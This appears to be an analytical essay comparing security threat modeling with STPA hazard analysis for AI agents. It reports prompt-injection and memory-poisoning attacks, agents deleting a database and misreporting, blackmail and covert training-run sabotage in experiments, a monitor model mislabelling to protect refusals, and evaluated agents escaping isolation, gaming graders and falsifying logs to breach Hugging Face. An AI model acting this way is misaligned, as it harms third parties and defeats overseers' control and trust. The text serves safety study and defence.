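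This is good evidence that security specialists can find unintended errors. But they had a broad brief and worked with safety specialists, and the paper's only experiment is an attack. The red team sent an email assistant a message with instructions to forward future emails about internal code to an outsider. The assistant saved the instructions in its memory and obeyed them in 4 of 10 relevant cases. When the red team told it to consult its memory before answering, the rate rose to more than 80%. A developer might well add the same instruction to make an assistant more reliable.

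### The seven additions of 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced a second edition with seven new modes. It describes six as attacks: tampering with the plugins and tools that agents obtain from suppliers, redirecting an agent's goal, false claims of authority between agents, hidden instructions in what an agent sees on a screen, misleading material planted early in a session, and abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools. The seventh is an agent's disclosure of its own design, which matters mainly because it helps attackers plan. Nearly half of the modes in the first edition came with a scenario that had no attacker, but none of the seven additions is mainly about accidents.

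One explanation is that attacks became the more urgent problem. Microsoft reports 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 in software for the Model Context Protocol, and 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also come into wide use, and the first edition had no dedicated entry for them. The team may also have had less to add about unintended errors, because the first edition already included hallucinations and misread instructions.

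The other explanation is the team's method. The first edition drew on interviews and on specialists from several fields, while the second drew on 12 months of red teamers attacking deployed agents, which would mostly find attacks. The team was also emphasizing attacks before that year of evidence. In the May press report *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan of the red team named four kinds of attack as the issues he considered most immediate: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and ways around human approval.

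Technology and method changed in the same year, so the announcement is not enough to determine which mattered more. A red team's results can show what an attacker is able to do, but to learn how often an agent makes mistakes in ordinary use, Microsoft would have to study records of that use. The seven additions are therefore not good evidence that accidents have become less important.

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, published after July 2026, supports this reading. It also announces the second version of a security company's taxonomy, and its largest addition is a class for agents that go wrong without any identifiable outside instruction. Cisco justifies the class by pointing to incidents. The other company updated its list within months of Cisco's update, after a year of attacks, and made different kinds of additions.

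Cisco's new class covers agents that exceed their authority, replace their goal, or game the measure of their success. The agent that emails the wrong Mike does none of these. It has permission to send email and is trying to do what the user asked, but it has chosen the wrong contact. A security team can therefore add a class for failures without attackers and still leave out ordinary mistakes.

### Cascades in the OWASP and MAESTRO lists

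The OWASP lists cover cascades better. The longer catalog, which MAESTRO's threat list reproduces, has an entry on cascading hallucinations, in which an agent's false outputs spread through the system. The entry gives an unpredictable model and a lack of checks on its output as warning signs, and it doesn't mention an adversary. MAESTRO adds 12 threats that it describes as neglected in the catalog, and nearly all of these are attacks. One that could happen by accident is a leak of one customer's conversation to another customer who uses the same agent.

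The shorter OWASP Top 10 has an entry for cascading failures. According to *Cascading Failures*, a training course by the security vendor Snyk, the first fault can be either a hallucinated decision or a malicious prompt, and the entry is about how the fault spreads rather than where it began. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* likewise refers to "a single fault or malicious event". Microsoft's post on the Top 10 gives a warning similar to Leveson's, that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would probably not approve.

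These lists therefore remind the analyst that errors spread, but they do not identify the particular error, such as a date that two countries write differently, or the point where a check would stop it. To find these, the analyst has to trace which agent relies on which other agent's output. Schneider's method of tracing a whole attack path would work equally well for a wrong date if the analyst thought to start with one.

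### How agents fail without an attacker

The largest collection of such failures comes from research on groups of agents working together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces (step-by-step records of what agents did) from seven popular frameworks. According to the abstract, they studied 150 traces closely to develop a classification of 14 failure modes. These fall into three groups: problems in the system's design or specification, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

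*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, which used about 200 traces, 42% of failures were specification issues, 37% were misalignment between agents and 21% were problems with verification. These groups resemble parts of an STPA control structure: the instructions a controller receives, the communication between controllers, and the feedback on whether a task succeeded. A STRIDE analyst would examine the same messages between agents, but would ask whether someone could forge or intercept them. Cemri and colleagues also argue that better models alone will not remove all of these failures, because a badly organized group of capable agents can still fail.

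Some of the failures persist in later models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents that investigate problems, built on models such as Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that agents ignored explicit instructions at a rate of 11.8%, approved a wrong result at 9.1%, and, as in the mistake about Mike, went ahead with an ambiguous task without asking for clarification at 6.8%.

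The labels behind these figures do not always identify a cause of failure. For Gemini 3 Flash, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of the successful traces and only 59% of the failed ones. Language models also assign many of the labels, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a testing suite unrelated to the threat-modeling framework of the same name, found that these models can disagree about why a run failed. More importantly, most of these failures would waste time and money without hurting anyone. The traces show that agents often make mistakes, but they don't show that mistakes cause more harm than attacks.

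The testing suite's main finding bears more directly on cascades. Most failures were silent errors of meaning, and the run often finished without any error message. For example, an agent can book a valid flight on the wrong day without triggering an alert. Failures are also difficult to diagnose afterwards. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, and notes that they work mainly from traces without explicitly using a map of which agents communicate. STPA's control structure contains such a map, which the analyst draws before anything goes wrong. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) says that empirical understanding of how faults arise and spread between components is still limited.

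The same symptom can also have a malicious cause. *LumiMAS* (2025) matches attacks and hallucinations to Cemri and colleagues' failure modes, and many of them share a failure mode. For example, an agent may stray from its goal because of prompt injection, a poisoned memory or a hallucination. The mapping is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a team could monitor for agents that stray from their goals without first knowing the cause.

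Benchmarks have begun to distinguish the causes of harm. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, sorts earlier tests into those where the user asks for something harmful, those where someone injects an instruction, and those where the user's request is innocent. The third group includes SEAM itself and the misbehavior category of another benchmark, OS-Harm. SEAM covers everyday dangers, such as allergies and drug interactions, that the agent can recognize only by combining two harmless facts from different screens. For example, a user might ask an agent to order a certain dessert for a party while a message in another window mentions a guest's nut allergy.

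A flawless threat model of the ordering system could still omit that allergy. An STPA analyst who had listed injury to a guest as a loss would ask when placing an order is unsafe and whether the agent has the information to tell. Neither kind of benchmark shows which cause does more harm in practice. SEAM does not compare harmful-action rates across benchmarks because the categories of harm differ. Its own tasks follow structured rules and use only two applications, both built for the test.

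### A deleted database and exposed passwords

The best-known accidental deletion by an agent involved the coding company Replit in July 2025. Cisco, which does not name the company, reports that a coding agent deleted a live production database during an explicit code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco classifies this as an agent exceeding its authority, with no attacker or exploit involved.

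Threat modeling could have found part of this. A production database is a data store, so an analyst using STRIDE would check it for tampering and denial of service, and would quickly identify deletion as a threat. The safeguards would depend on whom the analyst suspects. An analyst who trusts the agent might only strengthen the passwords that keep outsiders away, while one who draws a trust boundary between the coding tools and the live data would ask what the agent could do across it, and would probably give the agent credentials that do not work on the live database.

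STPA would lead more directly to two other weaknesses. A code freeze is a command from a higher controller, and STPA analysts are supposed to consider what happens if a lower controller does not follow a command. They would notice that the freeze depended entirely on the agent's compliance. They would also ask what happens if feedback is wrong. The false report could have led the owner to give up on recoverable data, and STRIDE does not obviously prompt analysts to ask about an honest mistake in a trusted component's report.

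Bryan and colleagues published their two scenarios of accidental deletion three months before the July incident. That is better evidence for the method than saying afterwards that it would have predicted the accident. Neither scenario is identical to the incident, but a team that had taken them seriously would have had a reason to keep the agent away from live data.

A case from 2026 favors threat modeling. Microsoft reports that within a week of OpenClaw's launch, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking credentials and API keys, which programs use as passwords. The people who installed OpenClaw presumably exposed them by mistake. Exposed credentials are among the first things an analyst looks for under information disclosure, because an attacker would want them. STPA could find the same problem, but only if the analyst's list of losses covered stolen credentials.

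Other, smaller accidents are also well documented. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalog of 63 failures in real deployments, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Bryan and colleagues list the malicious version, in which someone tricks an agent system into calling one of its components 100,000 times. A limit on calls would stop both the accidental and the malicious versions.

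### Limits that work whatever the cause

As that last example suggests, a proponent of attacker-first analysis could reply that developers may not need to foresee each accident if their defenses against attackers also limit accidents. The two most general defenses are least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and user confirmation before important actions. Google's questionnaire recommends both against rogue actions, whether accidental or caused by an attacker. Cisco distinguishes agents that drift from agents that someone redirects, partly because they call for different controls, but two controls on its list, least privilege and approval gates, would limit the harm from both.

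The reply is strong for the worst accidents. A coding agent without write access to the live database cannot delete it, whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, ignored one or obeyed an intruder. The advice agent could not have fired the employee if it had had read-only access to personnel files. In such cases, a developer can remove the dangerous permission without knowing what might cause the agent to use it.

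It is weaker when the harmful action is part of the agent's ordinary work. An email assistant must be able to write to Mike, and a booking agent must be able to book flights. Taking these powers away would make the agents useless. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules have trouble with context. For instance, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wants, or it may be a leak.

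Confirmation can help in these cases, but only if the user sees the details that matter. In one of Bryan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent asks for permission to send an email without showing the recipients or the contents. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not have it. A complete request can also fail if it is ambiguous. If the booking agent asks, "Book the flight for 4/3?", an American user who wants to travel on 3 April would read the date as correct and approve a flight on 4 March. The ambiguity that caused the agent's error also causes the user to miss it. Spelling out the month in the request would prevent this.

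Microsoft's red teamers found ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness, partly by wearing users out with requests. Tired users will also approve an agent's honest mistakes. In one of the fixes in the 2026 announcement, the system writes each approval request from the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it. This should help with accidents too, because a user who sees Mike's full address has some chance of noticing that he is the wrong Mike.

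Neither defense helps when the agent fails to act. Restricting the calendar agent's access will not make it notify a participant that a meeting has moved, and the user is never asked about a notice that the agent doesn't propose to send. The developer needs a rule that requires the notice, like the mustlist in Doshi and colleagues' design, but will write one only after realizing that someone could turn up at the wrong time.

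## Whether an agent that does harm unprompted is an attacker or an accident

Suppose the calendar agent overwrites a board meeting to resolve a conflict. The harm comes from the way the agent chose to do its job, so a security analyst looking for an attacker and a safety engineer looking for a broken part will both find nothing.

This kind of harm already happens in practice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw that submitted a code change to the software library matplotlib. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing his decision.

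Security engineers can treat such an agent as an attacker who is already inside the organization, while safety engineers can treat it as a controller with the wrong goal or a wrong picture of its situation. The two views lead to different safeguards.

### The agent as an insider

An insider is someone who misuses access that an organization gave them for legitimate work. Companies can't keep their own employees out, so they limit what each one can reach and watch for unusual behavior.

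*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents whose training gave them a subtly wrong goal. It argues that threat lists organized by type of attack misclassify such agents because there is no outside adversary. The survey compares them to employees who sincerely believe in a distorted version of their organization's goals. These employees seem loyal, pass security audits and do valuable work until an unusual situation exposes the difference. Google DeepMind adopted the insider view for its own planning in June 2026, but it told Axios (*Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*) that most incidents its monitoring had flagged came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively.

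The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider. This is true only because the survey defines an agentic insider as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves later. The definition does not establish how many real agents fit it, and the largest incident discussed below happened during an evaluation.

For the calendar agent, an analyst who takes the insider view asks what a disloyal assistant could do with the same three tools. It could delete any event or email anything in the calendar to anyone. The developer could respond by restricting deletions and keeping a copy of every event the agent changes. Both measures would limit the harm from overwriting the board meeting, even if nobody had thought about why the agent might do that. But the analyst has no particular reason to examine the instruction to resolve every conflict, which gave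 the agent a reason to overwrite the meeting.

### The agentic misalignment experiments

Much of the evidence for the insider view comes from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces where they could read company email and act without approval. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked defense blueprints when their goals or continued operation were at risk.

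In the blackmail test, a model that was about to be replaced could threaten to reveal an affair. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Another scenario allowed models to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that setup extremely contrived and said the experiments deliberately forced models to choose between failure and harm. Real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often a working agent would blackmail anyone. But because models from several companies did it, the behavior is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one company's training.

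Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test, according to The Next Web (2026). But whether good behavior on the test carries over to other situations can depend on how the model was trained. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar artificial scenarios, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. The researchers also trained on examples in which the AI gave difficult advice rather than facing the dilemma itself, and got the same improvement on their test with one twenty-eighth as much text. They expect this training to carry over to more situations because it resembles the test less.

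Lynch and colleagues then looked for new scenarios in which current models would misbehave. In one, a model works as a research agent at a fictional AI project. It has objected to a training run, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid this in 11 of them. In one trial it disabled the part of the training it objected to, let the run finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

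Eleven other models faced the same scenario. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention, and the other ten hid none in a combined 200 trials. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 trials but told the team.

It is hard to rank the models from these results. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still have a clean record over 20 trials about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The researchers also developed the scenario mainly by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have missed a version that would lead another model to commit sabotage. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 trials that it might be taking part in a test, so its behavior outside a test is uncertain.

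Another of their experiments is relevant to a common safeguard against insiders, having a second model watch the first. The researchers asked models to label records in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, where the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said the opposite label would be penalized, the rate was 16.7%. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the 85.6% error rate to 6.7%, but in most calls the model then gave no valid label.

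The researchers chose refusals about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the high rate may not apply to other subjects. Still, a company that uses a model to supervise agents needs to check whether its verdict depends on what will happen to the agent it is judging.

### The agent as a controller

STAMP treats the agent that overwrites the board meeting as a controller, and the analyst does not have to assume it is disloyal. Its control algorithm may be flawed, because the developer told the agent to resolve every conflict without limiting how. Its process model may also be wrong, because nothing in the calendar marks the meeting as fixed.

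The distinction matters when the developer chooses a fix. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead. Labeling the meeting "fixed" would help an agent that didn't know it was important, but would do little to stop one that knew and gave priority to clearing the conflict. Stopping the second agent requires a tool that refuses to change fixed events.

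*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to organize ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. In its model, people are the controller and the AI is inside the process they control, whereas in the calendar analysis the agent was the controller and the calendar was the process. Both descriptions can be right, since an agent usually takes commands from people and gives commands to tools.

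Barrett and colleagues went through each part of the control loop and asked how an advanced AI could undermine it. They put the answers in two kinds of table. One runs from effects to causes and is meant for engineers responsible for a particular system. The other runs from causes to effects and should be more useful to people who want to regulate AI or prevent a cause from arising.

In one entry, an AI has different goals from those its designer intended and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its goals. An operator who relies on a kill switch may therefore fail to stop it. Barrett and colleagues classify the cause as a failure of the operator's process model, because the operator misunderstands the AI. This description is useful because an operator can test whether the switch works without first finding out the AI's goals.

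Other entries do not depend on the AI's goals. An AI may process information so much faster than its operators that a correct command arrives too late. Regulation may also lag behind the technology, so nobody tells the operators which limits to enforce.

The study covers only one simple arrangement, during normal operation. It leaves out automated controllers, interactions among several agents, and people who deliberately subvert the controls. It also does not try to address alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. An analyst can use the tables to remember that an agent may have the wrong goal, but will need other methods to find out whether it does. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with alternatives, and they say no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every path to loss of control.

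### Three methods applied to a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses STPA and two related methods to examine a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The paper bases its description of the company on public documents.

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is meant for systems that exist only as a written concept. An analyst reads a description of how the system is supposed to work, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether every safety responsibility belongs to someone, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a description, so the researchers assembled one from safety policies and laws.

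They found about 50 problems of completeness or consistency. Four responsibilities had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict an agent and the duty to report incidents. The documents described sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and access controls, but not who decides what these should allow. The documents also named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could scale it back. The companies may have filled these gaps internally without publishing the details.

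One of the eight hazards the paper's STPA identified is that the company's safeguards do not match the abilities of the model it uses. In an unsafe control action linked to this hazard, the safety team stops the agent after it has produced something harmful. The team might have noticed the problem in time but had to wait for approval, or the warning might have been stuck in a queue.

Analysts use FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for harm that builds up while every control works as designed. They describe everyday activities, work out how each depends on the others, and ask what happens when several vary in acceptable ways at the same time. The researchers modeled six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing its changes and monitoring its sessions.

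They describe four ways the safeguards could weaken:

- Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each choice is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring still fits the old one.
- The agent's code and tests accumulate until they become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
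- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation of a change before examining the code, and so tends to confirm the explanation.

None of these patterns requires a badly behaved agent. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption. FRAM also works best when analysts can watch people at work, which outsiders could not do here. The researchers dropped one possible pattern, in which data leaks through side effects, because it seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. An analyst would have to check those assumptions at a real company.

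### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A month after the date on that paper, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, using a test called ExploitGym. It turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

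The first warning signs came from training in May, when agents began leaving each other messages on the shared service. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop it.

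The service went down on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and copies of private code.

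Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, after another internal alert.

OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

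Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers they had to submit, but they assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The attack therefore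 depended partly on a wrong process model. But METR also found that agents joined in while recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so it was not an innocent mistake about permission.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

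### An attack and a containment accident

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This made little difference to Hugging Face, because the intruders had still found exposed passwords and weaknesses in its systems and used them to take private data. A threat model written with human criminals in mind would have been a reasonable way to find those weaknesses. OpenAI's main advice to other organizations is to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

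For OpenAI, the same events were a failure to contain a test. A CAST investigator asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. The table below applies CAST to the two reports as an illustration. It is not a published analysis, and the explanation for the on-call staff's advice is a guess.

| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it could have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Rewarded agents that succeeded by going outside their tasks | The agents got the required results, and finding a shortcut is sometimes desirable |
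| Evaluation team | Gave agents impossible tasks and a great deal of time to work on them | The team wanted to measure maximum ability, and impossible tasks are hard to recognize |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Advised that the run did not have to stop | Hacking during a hacking test may have looked normal |
| OpenAI, 7 July | Resumed evaluations two days after discovering the compromise | Responders had blocked the known routes, and their leaders did not know how significant the agents' messages were |
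| Agents | Attacked another company | Their tasks were impossible, training had rewarded similar behavior, and they expected a check that did not exist |

OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident shows which controls were missing or too weak. Agents shared credentials and a service that did not keep their activity separate, and blocking direct internet access left indirect routes open. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and less closely in research runs. The company is also building a tool that can quickly halt every evaluation of a given type.

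The organizational changes include rules for when staff must escalate an agent's behavior and clearer authority to pause an activity. The month before the intrusion, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* had identified unassigned authority to pause agents as a gap in companies' public documents. It also described how slow procedures or delayed feedback might cause a safety team to stop an agent too late. Its analysis found a relevant weakness without hindsight, though it did not predict this incident or study OpenAI in particular.

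Press and industry accounts emphasize different parts of the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also covers weaknesses in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

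Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had also caused breaches during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfiguration is an accident by the developer, and a hazard analyst would ask who was responsible for checking the setup and what feedback would have revealed the error. A security analyst would add that the setup should have contained the models even when misconfigured. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies.

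### What each picture can hide

An investigator who treats the agents as attackers may focus on the model that misbehaved and overlook the conditions that encouraged it to do so. OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to the shared service. Removing one model would have left the impossible tasks and weak barriers in place for other models.

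In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. If that result holds up, the same model can be seriously dangerous in one setting and much less so in another, which is difficult to explain by a fixed malicious intent. However, these are the company's own tests, and a rate a hundred times lower may still be too high for a system that runs very large numbers of agents.

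Treating the incident as an accident has a different drawback, which is that it overlooks how agents can adapt to a fix. After the July compromise of the shared service, OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used. This would probably have been enough if the agents had escaped through a random fault. But they were searching for a way out, and they found another route within about a day of the restart, as an attacker adapting to a defense might. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning, so the barriers were under the most pressure when the intended solution was hardest to reach.

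Scale makes this worse. METR says that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a route past a barrier, independently of the others. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. Agents that can communicate need only one success, because the rest can copy it.

The accident view can also lead investigators to trust the wrong evidence. A flight recorder does not alter its data to influence whoever reads it, but the ExploitGym agents tried to alter records of their own actions because they expected the scoring program to read them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two statements may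 refer to different records, but either way, an investigator should compare an agent's account with logs the agent cannot reach.

A developer can use both views without deciding whether the agent is really an attacker. The developer can design barriers on the assumption that the agent will search for any route to its goal, whatever the reason, and can investigate an incident by asking what made the harmful route attractive. METR has proposed investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally involving independent researchers, to examine the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them.

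The instruction to resolve every conflict made the harmful route attractive to the calendar agent. Some conflicts have no acceptable solution, so a developer who never lets the agent leave a conflict unresolved has given it an impossible task.

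## What trials show about coverage, cost and repeatability

The calendar examples explain how threat modeling and STPA are supposed to work, but readers already know about the medical leak and the planted invitation. A trial has to show what analysts find when they haven't been told the problems in advance.

Suppose an agent has ten serious problems, and an analyst lists twelve possible problems, of which six are real. Precision, the share of listed problems that are real, is 6/12, or 50%. Recall, the share of real problems that made the list, is 6/10, or 60%. Recall measures coverage better, but it is harder to obtain because someone has to know about all ten problems. A trial can also record how many hours the work took and whether a second analyst produces the same list.

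### A research agent inside an AI company

AI companies publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. These frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify risks, but no systematic method. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius tested whether STPA could provide one.

Mylius's example is an agent that helps with research inside an AI company by planning and running experiments, changing code and browsing the web. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and a human reviewer check its work. Mylius took this setup from an earlier paper by Korbak and colleagues, which sketched an argument that the agent would be safe to use. He treated the whole company as the system, so his analysis covers the staff who can shut the agent down as well as the software.

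Mylius listed six losses and analyzed one, the unauthorized loss of intellectual property. He assumed that an existing threat model had supplied 18 hazards, published four of them, and analyzed one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He then explained four unsafe control actions in detail. He chose them as a cross-section and does not claim that they matter most.

| Unsafe control action | Causes that Mylius found |
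|---|---|
| Staff delay shutting the agent down after it tries to send code out | The company is under pressure to finish the research, and security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders |
| A command to clear the agent's memory does not work | The software has a bug, and nothing confirms that the memory is clear |
| The human reviewer reports that harmful work is trustworthy | The agent has persuaded the reviewer, and nobody checks the reviewer's decisions |
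| The agent uses stored files to keep information that a memory reset should remove | The designers assumed that it would use files only for its tasks |

The human and organizational causes are the most useful result. An analyst using STRIDE's standard pairings would ask whether someone could impersonate the reviewer, or whether the reviewer could later deny a decision, but not whether the agent could win the reviewer over. OWASP's lists include the exploitation of human trust, so a threat modeler who used them might find that cause. The security staff's weak authority would be harder to find because data flow diagrams don't show it. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face intrusion included clearer authority to pause an activity.

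Mylius's table also covers excessive caution. Staff could shut the agent down when it has done nothing wrong, or keep it off for too long after an investigation. Either would reduce the company's research output, which is another of the six losses in his analysis.

The trial has several limits. One person did the analysis, and nobody applied another method to the same agent. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He found causes that Korbak and colleagues had left out, but they had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive. He worked from a published description and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

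The trial's 18 hazards came from a threat model, so it shows what STPA can add to threat modeling but not how well STPA would work as a replacement. If the threat model had missed a hazard, an analyst following the later steps would have had no reliable way to find it.

### Software built on language models

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has used STPA to look for gaps in testing. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyzes a system that answers questions about military planning orders. An order can be more than 100 pages long, so such a system could save planners a lot of time, but a wrong answer could lead to a bad decision.

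Schulker identified 17 unsafe control actions. For example, the system might retrieve irrelevant records, answer too late or give unauthorized people access, and the user might fail to check its answers. He then compared the list with the kinds of measurements researchers were using to evaluate language models. Some measurements had no bearing on the losses he wanted to prevent. He found nothing in the research literature to help measure the security problems on his list.

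That was in January 2024, and researchers have since published many security tests for language models. Comparing existing tests with the table of unsafe control actions is still a good use of STPA. The calendar agent's developer might have thorough tests of whether the agent finds a free hour, and discover from the table that none of them checks whether it notifies every participant.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) also applied STPA to AI. According to Mylius, their case studies cover narrow-purpose systems and give specific examples of unsafe control actions and related loss scenarios. Case studies like these and Schulker's show that analysts can apply STPA to AI software, but they can't show how much the analysts missed.

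### A contest between attackers and defenders

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise in which the institute came closer to measuring recall. The exercise used a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises with the help of an AI agent. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defenses. The attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the design, used a modified version of it to plan attacks.

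The two teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards. The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers found, a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers then proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated 10 of the 21, or 48%. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but on these figures the defenders anticipated 10 out of 21, or about 48%. If the 21 attacks had been a random sample of all possible attacks, this result would be consistent with a true share of about 28% to 68%. The sample was not random, because the attackers were using a version of the defenders' method and may have overlooked the same things. If they did, the defenders' real coverage was lower than 48%.

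As Young and Leveson argue, a defender doesn't always have to anticipate an attack to stop it. The exercise could have tested this claim, but Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of the unanticipated attacks succeeded. They also don't report how many of the attacks the defenders prepared for were never proposed by the attackers, so the exercise gives no figure for precision.

Both teams used a form of STPA-Sec, so the exercise cannot show whether defenders using STRIDE would have done better or worse. Another group could test this by repeating the exercise with a STRIDE team defending the same system.

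### What an analysis costs

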